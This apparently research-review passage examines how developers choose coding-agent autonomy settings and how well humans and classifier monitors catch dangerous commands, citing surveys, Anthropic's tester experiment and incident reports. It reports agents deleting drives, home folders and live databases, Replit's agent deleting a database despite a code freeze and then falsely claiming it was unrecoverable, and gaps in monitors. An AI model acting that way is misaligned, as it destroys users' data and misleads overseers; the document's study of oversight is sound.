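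Interruptions could rise simply because users see fewer prompts. Under manual approval, a user who dislikes the agent's next action can refuse it, but without a prompt they have to interrupt. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each user message in Claude Code sets off around 10 actions on average. If 15.8% of actions trigger a prompt, as in Kiro, and users refuse 7% of prompts, as the March figure implies, manual approval produces about 11 refusals per 100 turns. On this rough estimate, removing prompts from another 20% of sessions would turn about two refusals per 100 turns into interruptions, which is half of the observed rise. The effect could be larger because allow rules remove prompts from other sessions too.

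People rarely seem to interrupt because of danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason Claude identified was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32%. Another 17% occurred because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Other common reasons were that users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Some of the corrections may have stopped harmful actions, but the interruption rate mainly measures how often people redirect the work, so it is a poor substitute for the share of harmful actions that users catch.

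*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial outside check on Anthropic's data. It collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. The Claude Code users among them interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. After about 46% of prompts, they let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. They did this about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the committed code as when they wrote some of it themselves. Handing over the coding therefore didn't make these users passive, although early adopters who publish their logs may be more engaged than most users.

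The two datasets differ on how often the agent stops to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found clarification requests in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted the agent. If 3% is typical, users can't rely on the agent to tell them when it needs supervision.

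The best sign that users who give agents more autonomy can handle it comes from Anthropic's study of expertise, which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task by how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. The rating therefore partly reflects how well the person supervised. The agent took about 12 actions per message in expert sessions and five in novice sessions. The relationship held after controlling for the kind and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model.

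Experts also recovered more often when a session ran into trouble. Of these sessions, 15% of experts' ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of novices'. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, while other users abandoned 5–7% of theirs. However, the study measured how much work the agent did per message, not which autonomy setting the user had chosen. Users with expertise in a task may also be unable to spot a dangerous command. For example, an accountant who notices a wrong rule in a bookkeeping script may not know what `git reset --hard` does.

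Longer turns also make the rise in interruptions look less impressive. If experienced users' turns were as long as the experts' and new users' turns as long as the novices', interruptions would fall from about 1% of actions for new users to 0.75% for experienced users. That assumption is uncertain, because someone can use Claude Code for months and still be a novice at a particular task.

Each interpretation is probably right about a different risk. Experienced users seem to keep supervising the quality of the work by redirecting the agent and correcting its results. They probably supervise dangerous actions less, because a deletion, for example, can finish in under a second, too fast for even an attentive user to interrupt.

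Anthropic's emphasis also changed within six months. In February it argued against requiring people to approve every action, partly because experienced users seemed to be monitoring actively. In August, when it made a classifier the default, it argued that many users approve actions without reviewing them. Both could be true, since people may watch an agent's work but pay little attention to approval prompts. However, the August post has no new evidence about how well users monitor agents.

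### Human involvement by task and risk

In its API data, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both numbers are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. To explain the difference, Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, although it couldn't measure API users' experience directly.

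People aren't necessarily choosing badly when they are less involved in complex work. In the cost model, the best autonomy level depends on the possible loss rather than the complexity of the task. An agent can write a compiler in an isolated folder with little risk, while a one-line change to a payment system could be expensive.

The same study contains a more relevant comparison, between the risk of an agent's actions and its autonomy. Claude scored both from 1 to 10 for 998,481 tool calls, and the researchers averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders scored 1.7 and 7.6. Good choices would produce this pattern of less autonomy for riskier actions. But the riskiest group the study lists, inserting hidden code that steals access keys, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy.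 Anthropic says many actions of this kind were probably security tests.

Few groups scored high on both risk and autonomy. Risky actions were rare at every level of autonomy (only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible), so this would happen even if risk and autonomy were unrelated. Comparing the autonomy of high-risk and low-risk actions within the same kind of work would be a fairer test of whether people withhold autonomy when the risk is high.

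Some users adjust their setting to the task. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who usually works in auto mode but checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all coding but switches to manual checks when Claude reviews colleagues' code for them. Anthropic published these accounts to promote auto mode, so they are evidence that such switching is practical but don't establish that it is common.

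### The claim that users leave autonomy unused

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is the length of Claude Code turns. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then declined somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more limited work tasks.

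Anthropic cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. By the time Baumann and colleagues wrote, the corresponding estimate for leading agents was 12 hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in their data lasted 55 minutes. As Anthropic acknowledges, the two measures aren't directly comparable, because METR's figure is the time a person would need and an agent may do the same work much faster. A 45-minute turn could contain more than five hours of human work. A 50% success rate is also a weak reason to leave an agent alone with an important task.

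Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, based on Claude Code data from an analytics company, describes an agent that ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. Jellyfish classified 83% of the longest turns as having low supervision, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. But it defined supervision as the percentage of a turn's time in which a person was actively involved, which tends to fall as turns get longer, even if the person does just as much.

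Anthropic also notes that its longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced jumps. It suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed. Jellyfish Research found a less steady pattern. The 99.9th percentile stayed at around 70–100 minutes with Claude Opus 4.6, rose above 150 minutes soon after people began using Opus 4.7, and then settled near 90. This suggests that a new model can change how long people let an agent run, at least for a while.

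At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Employees may have intervened less because the agent needed less help. If so, the change was sensible and doesn't imply that they supervised too closely in August.

The effect of auto mode is stronger evidence that settings were limiting agents. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the previous default, so many of the earlier pauses probably came from the approval setting rather than the model's limits. But a setting that limits a capable agent may still be appropriate, such as when a developer approves every command near a production database.

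## Damage recorded under different settings

The evidence on how much damage agents do under each setting consists of one statistical comparison by Anthropic and individual reports of lost files and databases. Nobody measured how well the users involved would have supervised the agent, so this evidence only partly shows how well they chose their settings.

### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

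In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. It included only sessions from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file; 7 meant production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a live database; and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

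Among flagged sessions under manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for. The share was 2.4% in auto mode, Claude Code's classifier-reviewed mode. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, and the company concludes that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions. It doesn't give a figure for bypass mode or the number of sessions. Chance could easily produce this gap if each group had 100 sessions, about six of them harmful under manual approval and two in auto mode, but would be an unlikely explanation if each had thousands.

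Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two settings would have the same rate of serious harm per session. Auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption, so its sessions may well contain more actions that could trigger a flag. Those longer sessions would also give the agent more opportunities to do harm, which would make the 2.4% more impressive.

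The comparison is also a poor measure of how well users answer permission prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether the grading model treated approval of a prompt as an explicit request. If it did, the harm counted under manual approval came mostly from commands that ran without a prompt, for example under a broad allow rule. If it didn't, the 6.3% includes both those commands and ones that users saw and approved.

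### How the choice of task could produce the gap

People may choose manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and the Gusto engineer checks each tool call in such sessions. A difference in damage between settings may therefore reflect a difference between tasks, a problem known as confounding. The severity scale makes this problem worse because a 7 stands for production-level harm, which a session that never touches a production system will rarely cause.

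The table shows two invented cases, each with 1,000 flagged sessions per setting. Serious harm occurs only in sessions with production access.

| Invented case | Setting | Sessions with production access | Of these, sessions with serious harm | Share of all 1,000 sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The setting makes no difference | Manual approval | 630 | 63 (10%) | 6.3% |
| The setting makes no difference | Classifier-reviewed mode | 240 | 24 (10%) | 2.4% |
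| Manual approval is safer | Manual approval | 700 | 63 (9%) | 6.3% |
| Manual approval is safer | Classifier-reviewed mode | 200 | 24 (12%) | 2.4% |

Both cases reproduce Anthropic's percentages exactly. In one, the setting has no effect on harm. In the other, manual approval prevents a quarter of the serious harm that production work would cause under the classifier, even though the percentages make manual approval look 2.6 times as dangerous.

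The gap at every severity level doesn't rule this out, because production damage may also be counted in the lower levels. That would happen if each level includes all harm at or above it, as the label "7+" suggests.

The tasks done in each mode would have to differ greatly to explain the whole gap. In May and June, Claude Code still started in manual approval, so many of the manual sessions probably came from people who had never changed the setting and were doing ordinary work. Auto mode users may have differed in other ways, such as having more experience or better backups. The direction of Anthropic's result is plausible because its classifier also caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did in a separate experiment, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

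Anthropic changed the default first for the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Comparing how the rate of serious harm changed in the two groups would remove much of the effect of task choice, because most users in the first group had not picked the new setting for a particular job.

### Losses in bypass mode

In November 2025 a photographer in Greece, whom the press identified only as Tassos M, was using Google's coding agent Antigravity to build a program that sorts photos by rating. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) describes him as a non-developer who knew a little HTML, CSS and JavaScript. He was running the agent in Turbo mode, which runs commands without user input. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, the agent tried to clear the project's cache but ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`,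 which deletes everything on the D: drive. The `/q` option suppresses Windows' own request for confirmation, so Tassos saw no prompt before the deletion. He had backups of most of the files. He told other users that he shared responsibility with the tool's creator, and Google told The Register that it was investigating.

OpenAI investigated a similar fault in Codex in July 2026. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who wrote that the model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files in "a handful" of reported cases. This happened most often when users had enabled full access and ran Codex without a sandbox or its AI reviewer. The model tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, to a temporary folder, then mistakenly deleted the real home folder. The tech investor Matt Shumer, who lost almost all the files on a Mac that month, acknowledged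 using full access, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI said such deletions shouldn't happen even in unprotected mode. The company promised extra safeguards and documentation that steers people toward safer modes. The setting probably determined whether this mistake caused a loss, because Codex's usual sandbox should stop the deletion of a home folder even if nobody is watching.

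A Cursor user lost far more than Tassos did in a comparable mode. In the support thread *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, the user describes asking the agent to copy a Git repository to the computer. The agent also tried to clear a build folder. Two Windows command-line programs interpreted the quotation marks in its command differently, and the deletion spread across the main drive. The user had turned on automatic running of all commands and saw no prompt. A Cursor employee replied that the mode had worked as intended and recommended "Ask Every Time" or a list of allowed commands.

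The user explained that the point of automatic running was to trust the agent with simple tasks, and that the agent had never done anything like this in more than a year. But the user had no backups of files that a business depended on, so the possible loss was much larger than for Tassos. Bypass mode was a poor choice on that computer, even though the task sounded harmless.

Manual approval might not have saved the files. The user would have seen a command to delete a build folder, and few people would notice that its quotation marks made it dangerous. The Cursor employee conceded that asking for confirmation doesn't fully remove the risk.

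Frequent prompts may also push people toward bypass mode. In *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, another user reported a similar loss. Staff called the fault a known class of bugs, said Cursor had no file sandbox on Windows, and advised limiting which commands could run automatically. A participant objected that almost everything required manual confirmation with Cursor's list of allowed commands. Another suggested running Cursor under a separate Windows account that can open only the project's folders, which would limit the damage in any mode without adding prompts.

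### A loss in classifier-reviewed mode

The same kind of faulty command also ran when a second model was supposed to review the agent's actions. In *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash*, a Cursor user running a July 2026 version reported that the agent wiped most of the desktop while trying to remove a leftover build folder. The user had told the agent to go ahead with a proposed fix, but no prompt appeared for the deletion. The user later estimated the loss at about 178 GB and had to reinstall Windows, but had backups.

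A Cursor employee asked which mode had been on and recommended Auto-review, Cursor's classifier-reviewed mode, as one way to stop commands like this from running unattended. The user answered that Auto-review was already on. This is the user's own report, and the thread doesn't establish whether the reviewing model misjudged the command or never examined it. The user may not have chosen the mode, since it is Cursor's default. The employee said the most reliable protection was a hook, a small program that runs before each command and can refuse recursive deletions in every mode.

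### Losses that depended mainly on access

Some losses depended less on the autonomy setting than on what the agent could access. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the development platform Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze" and despite instructions not to proceed without human approval.

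Lemkin had asked for something like manual approval, but only in his written instructions. According to SaaStr, those instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit had no way to enforce the freeze. It offered no planning-only mode, and the app used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin's team had not realized. Neither account mentions a permission prompt. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate development and production databases, better recovery tools and a planning-only mode. The incident is weak evidence that Lemkin chose a setting badly, because the product lacked the one he wanted.

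The dispute over Amazon's Kiro is also about access. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report from February 2026. Four people told the newspaper that engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had let Kiro make changes in mid-December, and that the agent deleted and recreated an environment. A customer-facing service was interrupted for 13 hours. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, and the agent had the same permissions as its operator.

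Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one region and led to no customer inquiries. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. AWS told The Decoder that, by default, Kiro requests authorization before acting.

Neither side says whether the engineer saw an approval prompt, so the engineer may have approved the deletion or turned approval off earlier. Amazon is right that narrower access would have prevented the loss, but when an agent has broad access, requiring a person to approve its actions is one of the few remaining protections. After the event, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access.

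### What incident reports can and cannot show

Incident reports are good evidence of how a poor setting leads to a loss. In the Antigravity case and both Cursor cases with a known setting, the user had asked for something constructive, and the damage came from a cleanup step that the agent added. A user who judges the risk by the request alone will underestimate it, because an agent asked to do something harmless, such as cloning a repository, can still run a deletion command.

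Many reports omit the autonomy setting. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* records that Claude Opus 5 erased all 22 tables of a developer's live database in July 2026. It notes that the developer had granted production access, but not whether an approval prompt appeared. A prompt might not have helped, because the command was `prisma migrate diff`, whose name suggests a harmless comparison. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the technical fault and the missing remote backups, but also omits the setting.

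Some accounts also rely on the agent's own explanation, which can be wrong. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he then restored it. An agent's statement that it "panicked" or misread a path is generated text, so investigators need the command log to confirm it.

Incident reports can't show how often a setting leads to damage, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong or prompts that led them to refuse a deletion. If 80% of reported deletions occurred in bypass mode and a quarter of all sessions used it, reported deletions would be 12 times as common per session in bypass mode as in the other settings. But people who approved a deletion themselves may be too embarrassed to report it. If users of the other settings were only a quarter as likely as bypass users to report a deletion, the true ratio in this example would be three.

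## What developers say about how they set and supervise agents

Usage logs record which setting a person picked, but not why they picked it or how closely they read the approval prompts they still received. In 2026, several research groups published surveys and interviews that covered both, sometimes for the same people. This evidence relies on developers' own accounts, and none of the surveys measured how many harmful actions a respondent would catch.

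### Autonomy depends more on the developer than on the activity

For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Yinan Wu and colleagues surveyed current users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They recruited through social media posts and referrals, mostly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. Respondents could receive $6, which attracted some dubious answers. From 583 submissions, the researchers first removed 122, including duplicates, failed attention checks and five respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models. They then removed 251 people recruited through social media who had finished in under 13 minutes. A manual review excluded seven more, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", which left 203 responses.

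The time limit removed two-thirds of the social media responses that had passed the earlier checks, probably including some from honest people who answer quickly. It removed nobody from Prolific, and the main results pointed in the same direction in both groups, so the limit probably didn't produce them. The final respondents were still volunteers; 64% were in the United States, and half used agents daily.

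Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). About half gave a 4 or 5 for testing and for documentation, compared with 39% for security and compliance and 34% for planning. But ratings for every activity ranged from 1 to 5. Some developers gave more autonomy than others across activities, and these differences explained 27.6% of the variance in the ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%.

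The other 70.3% could contain sensible adaptation, noise or both. Suppose one developer gives an agent a 5 for testing and a 1 for planning, while another, whose tests run against a live database, does the reverse. Each developer and each activity would average 3, so all the variation would count as unexplained even if both developers had chosen well. A respondent who picked randomly between 3 and 4 would add to the same 70.3%. Wu and colleagues had only one rating per person and activity, so they could not separate adaptation from noise. The 2.1% therefore means that developers disagree about which activities deserve more autonomy, but they may still be adapting to risks that differ from project to project.

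### Careful code reviewers often approve actions unread

About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these 105 developers, 61% often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. The share was 67% among the other developers, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

The 61% includes anyone who often approves even one kind of action without reading the requests, such as a developer who reads every deletion request but not requests to use the internet. Among all respondents, the share who often did this ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and other outside services. Even 21% is worrying for sensitive files, because reviewing the code afterwards can't undo a leaked password.

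Developers who inspected diffs of the agent's changes were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production configurations. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

### Little sign that developers compensate for giving more autonomy

Wu's team tested whether developers who give agents more autonomy compensate by reading the remaining prompts more closely or by adding other protection. This is the closest any of these surveys came to testing whether settings fit the people who choose them. The team compared autonomy in each of the 11 activities with how often developers approved each of the seven kinds of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 pairs, developers who gave more autonomy also approved more actions this way. The team also compared autonomy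 with the use of ten safeguards and found no significant association in any of the 110 pairs.

The 48 results overlap heavily, because the same people supplied all the ratings and someone who gives high autonomy in one activity tends to do so in others, though the correlations were weak to moderate (0.16 to 0.43). With about 200 respondents, the researchers could also have missed a weak tendency to add safeguards. They found no association, so there was also no clear sign that high-autonomy developers used fewer safeguards than everyone else.

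Under the cost model, developers can sensibly give an agent more autonomy and read less of its output in a sandbox, but they need other protection if the agent has production access. The survey shows no sign that high-autonomy developers add such protection, but it also didn't record what the agent could access during each activity, so some of these developers may have chosen well and others badly.

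People may also compensate in ways that approval habits don't capture. In the survey, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. Anthropic found that interruptions rise with experience, which fits a shift from approving to monitoring. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards planning, based on observations of 19 experienced developers working on their own projects and an analysis of 102 Reddit threads. Some developers put more effort into the plan so that they could watch the agent less. While it ran, they planned the next task, supervised another agent or watched YouTube.

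A good plan can prevent misunderstandings, and some of the Reddit users listed the files an agent was allowed to change. But a limit written into a plan doesn't block a command, as Jason Lemkin discovered when Replit's agent deleted his database. Park and colleagues selected the threads with the most passages about supervision, so their sample probably overrepresents people who take supervision seriously.

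### Awareness of incidents and work on safety-critical systems

In Wu's survey, 70% of respondents who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who had not. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and how they had been recruited.

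The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported more approval without review than other respondents for six of the seven kinds of action. If their agents had access to those systems, this is the opposite of what the cost model recommends. But someone who works on a medical device might use an agent only for its simulator.

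These results can't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless, or that autonomy reduces scrutiny. Wu's team questioned each person only once, so they don't know which came first. A developer who approved a harmful command without reading it may have learned about incidents that way. A deadline could lead someone both to grant more autonomy and to skim prompts. Some people tend to choose high ratings or tick many boxes whatever the question, which makes unrelated answers look connected. This habit can't fully explain the results, because autonomy in documentation and research had no significant association with unreviewed approval.

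### Evidence that scrutiny rises with risk

Salerno and colleagues found more adaptation to risk. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission prompts. Respondents could select several statements.

| What respondents said about permission prompts | Share of 107 |
| --- | --- |
| They read them carefully | 47.7% |
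| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They check writes, deletions and requests for higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| They are more careful at work than on personal projects | 30.8% |
| They are more likely to approve in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |

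Most of this matches the cost model's recommendations. In addition, 61.7% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never let it run commands with full administrator rights.

Time pressure can override these habits. One interviewee said that, with three hours to deliver some work, they read none of the code and only tested that it ran before shipping it. Another often approved prompts without much thought when in a rush. Some skimming is reasonable under a deadline because the time spent answering each prompt matters more, but a bad command can still do just as much damage.

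Some developers adjust what an agent may do. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 professional developers, held between November 2025 and January 2026. One had removed his agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he hadn't intended. Another insisted on reviewing each proposed change separately. The developers had invented these restrictions without guidance from their employers.

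Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found similar differences among 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. One kept a deny list of things the agent must never delete, and another used the default mode and hadn't "messed around with the configurations too much". Several adjusted how closely they supervised the agent to suit the work. A developer who builds prototypes was happy to let the agent "run wild", while one whose code had to fit into a larger system read every line.

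Some of the same developers trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One said of an agent using an unfamiliar library, "I usually will have to trust the model". Reading the code more closely wouldn't have helped this developer much, but a colleague who knows the library might have.

### How both findings can be true

The two surveys seem to disagree because they compare different things. Salerno's team asked people whether they treat some requests more carefully than others, while Wu's team compared people with one another.

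Suppose one developer closely reads 90% of deletion requests and 50% of requests to run tests, while another closely reads 40% and 10%. Both could truthfully say that they adapt to risk, because both read a larger share of deletion requests, but the second developer reads less of both kinds. If the second developer also gives agents more autonomy, comparing the two will show the pattern Wu's team found.

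People may therefore adjust in the right direction, but from a starting point based more on personal habit than on risk. Neither survey shows whether they adjust enough. Whether reading 40% of deletion requests is enough, for example, could depend on how good someone's backups are.

### Why developers grant or withhold autonomy

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, studied how much autonomy developers would accept, which may differ from what they allow now. They emailed 8,000 developers at Microsoft, received 1,193 responses and kept 448 after excluding incomplete, careless or empty ones. Participants described in their own words where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models rated 1,535 answers about specific tasks on a five-level scale, and two researchers who coded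 a sample by hand agreed closely with the models.

In 74% of the answers, developers wanted to keep at least a required sign-off. In another 10%, they would let the AI go ahead unless they vetoed it, and in 16% they accepted full automation. The 74% could include developers who run an agent in bypass mode but read all the code before merging it, because a required sign-off is not the same as manual approval.

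The type of task mattered more here than in Wu's survey. Developers accepted less autonomy in design and planning than in writing code, and more in testing, code review and security checks. But differences between individual developers were important in both surveys. In this survey, task types, the developers' ratings of the tasks and their personal traits together explained 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy, and other differences between developers explained another 42%. The 42% may be somewhat inflated, because several answers from one person often came from the same piece of text.

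Choudhuri and colleagues also examined what predicted a willingness to give up the required sign-off:

- Developers who were more comfortable with risk, or had more experience with AI tools, were more willing.
- They were more willing when a task was mentally demanding. One participant explained that there was "simply too much work to do" to keep doing it personally.
- They were less willing when they identified with a task and enjoyed it for its own sake.
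- How important they considered the task, how accountable they felt for it and how long they had worked in software made no clear difference.

Only some of these reasons are relevant to whether an autonomy level is a good fit. A heavy workload makes it harder to find time for each review, and experience with AI may help a person judge how often an agent goes wrong. Enjoying a task has little to do with how much damage a mistake would do. Developers who felt more accountable were less willing to let AI produce the work at all, but once developers had accepted AI-produced work, accountability no longer clearly predicted whether they insisted on approving it.

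Developers in Wu's survey stepped in mostly to correct the agent's work. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Such commands may be rarer, so the figure doesn't show that developers care less about them.

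Wu's team also asked what would make developers willing to grant more autonomy. Of the 175 who answered, 66% wanted more reliable work. About a third wanted to see what the agent does and why, a similar share wanted firmer limits on it, and 19% wanted ways to contain or undo mistakes. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a survey of 860 Microsoft developers, likewise found demand for explicit limits on an AI system's authority and for giving it only the access a task requires.

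These conditions are sensible, and a sandbox or a reliable way to undo changes would reduce losses even for an inattentive user. But they all concern the agent or the tool, and none of the categories in Wu's analysis covers the developer's own ability to notice a harmful action. In the cost model, that ability can determine whether manual approval or a classifier is the better choice. Developers may not have mentioned it because they were asked what would make them trust an agent with more.

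### How far to trust these accounts

Salerno's figure of 33.6% for people who say they have become less careful is probably too low, as Salerno's team also suspects, because people can't report lapses they didn't notice. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without checking it properly. Some had done so deliberately because little was at stake. Others recognized the lapse only afterwards, and one said that when busy, "I might not even realize". In a follow-up experiment with 36 people, participants who missed defects in an agent's code were often highly confident.

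Answers also depend on the wording. In Salerno's survey, 47.7% said they read permission prompts carefully, but 70.1% of the same 107 people said they pay close attention to permissions. The statements aren't identical, but the 22-point gap shows that such figures measure attention only loosely. Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with the roughly 17% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused early in a session. Careful readers may often fail to recognize a dangerous command, or the testers may have cared less about the outcome than people working on their own projects.

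Bappy and colleagues interviewed developers, 14 of whom then completed a coding task with an agent, so the study could compare what they said with what they did. Although these developers had just discussed security at length, at least 12 of the 14 left it out of their first prompt. Only two caught security problems that the task description hadn't mentioned. The study setting may have made participants look less careful than they are at work, and one said he wouldn't have accepted the same result in his job.

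Self-reports can also understate attention. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. Twenty said in interviews that the label hadn't changed their criteria, but the participants as a group looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% when it was complex. Reviewers can take longer while applying the same criteria, so the results don't strictly conflict, but the interviews alone wouldn't have revealed the extra time.

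The phrase "without close review" is also a problem for Wu's results, because a quick review can be effective. An experienced developer may recognize `rm -rf` as a deletion command at a glance, while a beginner may study it for a minute and still approve it. The experienced developer would report less scrutiny but have the higher catch rate. If many high-autonomy developers are like the experienced one, the 48 associations would exaggerate the danger of their choices.

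## Experiments on approving an agent's actions

Experimenters can measure how often people refuse harmful actions by planting harmful requests among ordinary ones and counting the refusals. Developers' own accounts can't show this, because nobody knows which of the requests they approved were harmful. Several research groups ran such experiments with AI agents in 2026. The results mostly concern how well people supervise an agent rather than how well they choose its autonomy level, because the experimenters usually decided what each participant had to approve.

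### Permission screens and browser warnings before agents

Software asked people for permission long before coding agents existed. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied the screens that Android showed before installing an app, which listed the access the app wanted. Few users paid attention to these screens or understood them, according to a summary in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026).

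One cause of such inattention is habituation, in which people pay less attention to a signal after seeing it repeatedly. Salerno and colleagues cite research that found this effect with security dialogs. But people's responses also depend on a warning's appearance and wording. Devdatta Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study of browser warnings in everyday use found that a warning's effectiveness depended strongly on its design. Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell found in a 2010 field experiment that people tend to accept a consent dialog without much thought if it resembles familiar boilerplate. People can therefore be habituated to a prompt they have never seen before, because it looks like others they have clicked through.

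Permission prompts in coding agents have both problems. They appear often, and they usually use the same kind of box for deleting a folder as for running the tests.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic checked how auto mode handled the same commands.

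The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked it in 937, or 89%. In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester approved, and in six cases the tester refused a command that auto mode allowed. Both stopped the command in 137 cases, and both allowed it in the remaining 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
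| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added almost nothing as a second check. If every command had needed approval from both a tester and auto mode, 943 (89.6%) would have been blocked, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

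Willison, who thinks auto mode is better than constant approval, pointed out that it still missed 11% of the commands and asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results. In his example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, but the download command runs a second program that steals data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and a person asked to approve the command would probably see an ordinary setup step.

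### How much of the decline is habituation

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed about the same. Habituation would produce this decline among testers, and laboratory research on vigilance also gives reason to expect it.

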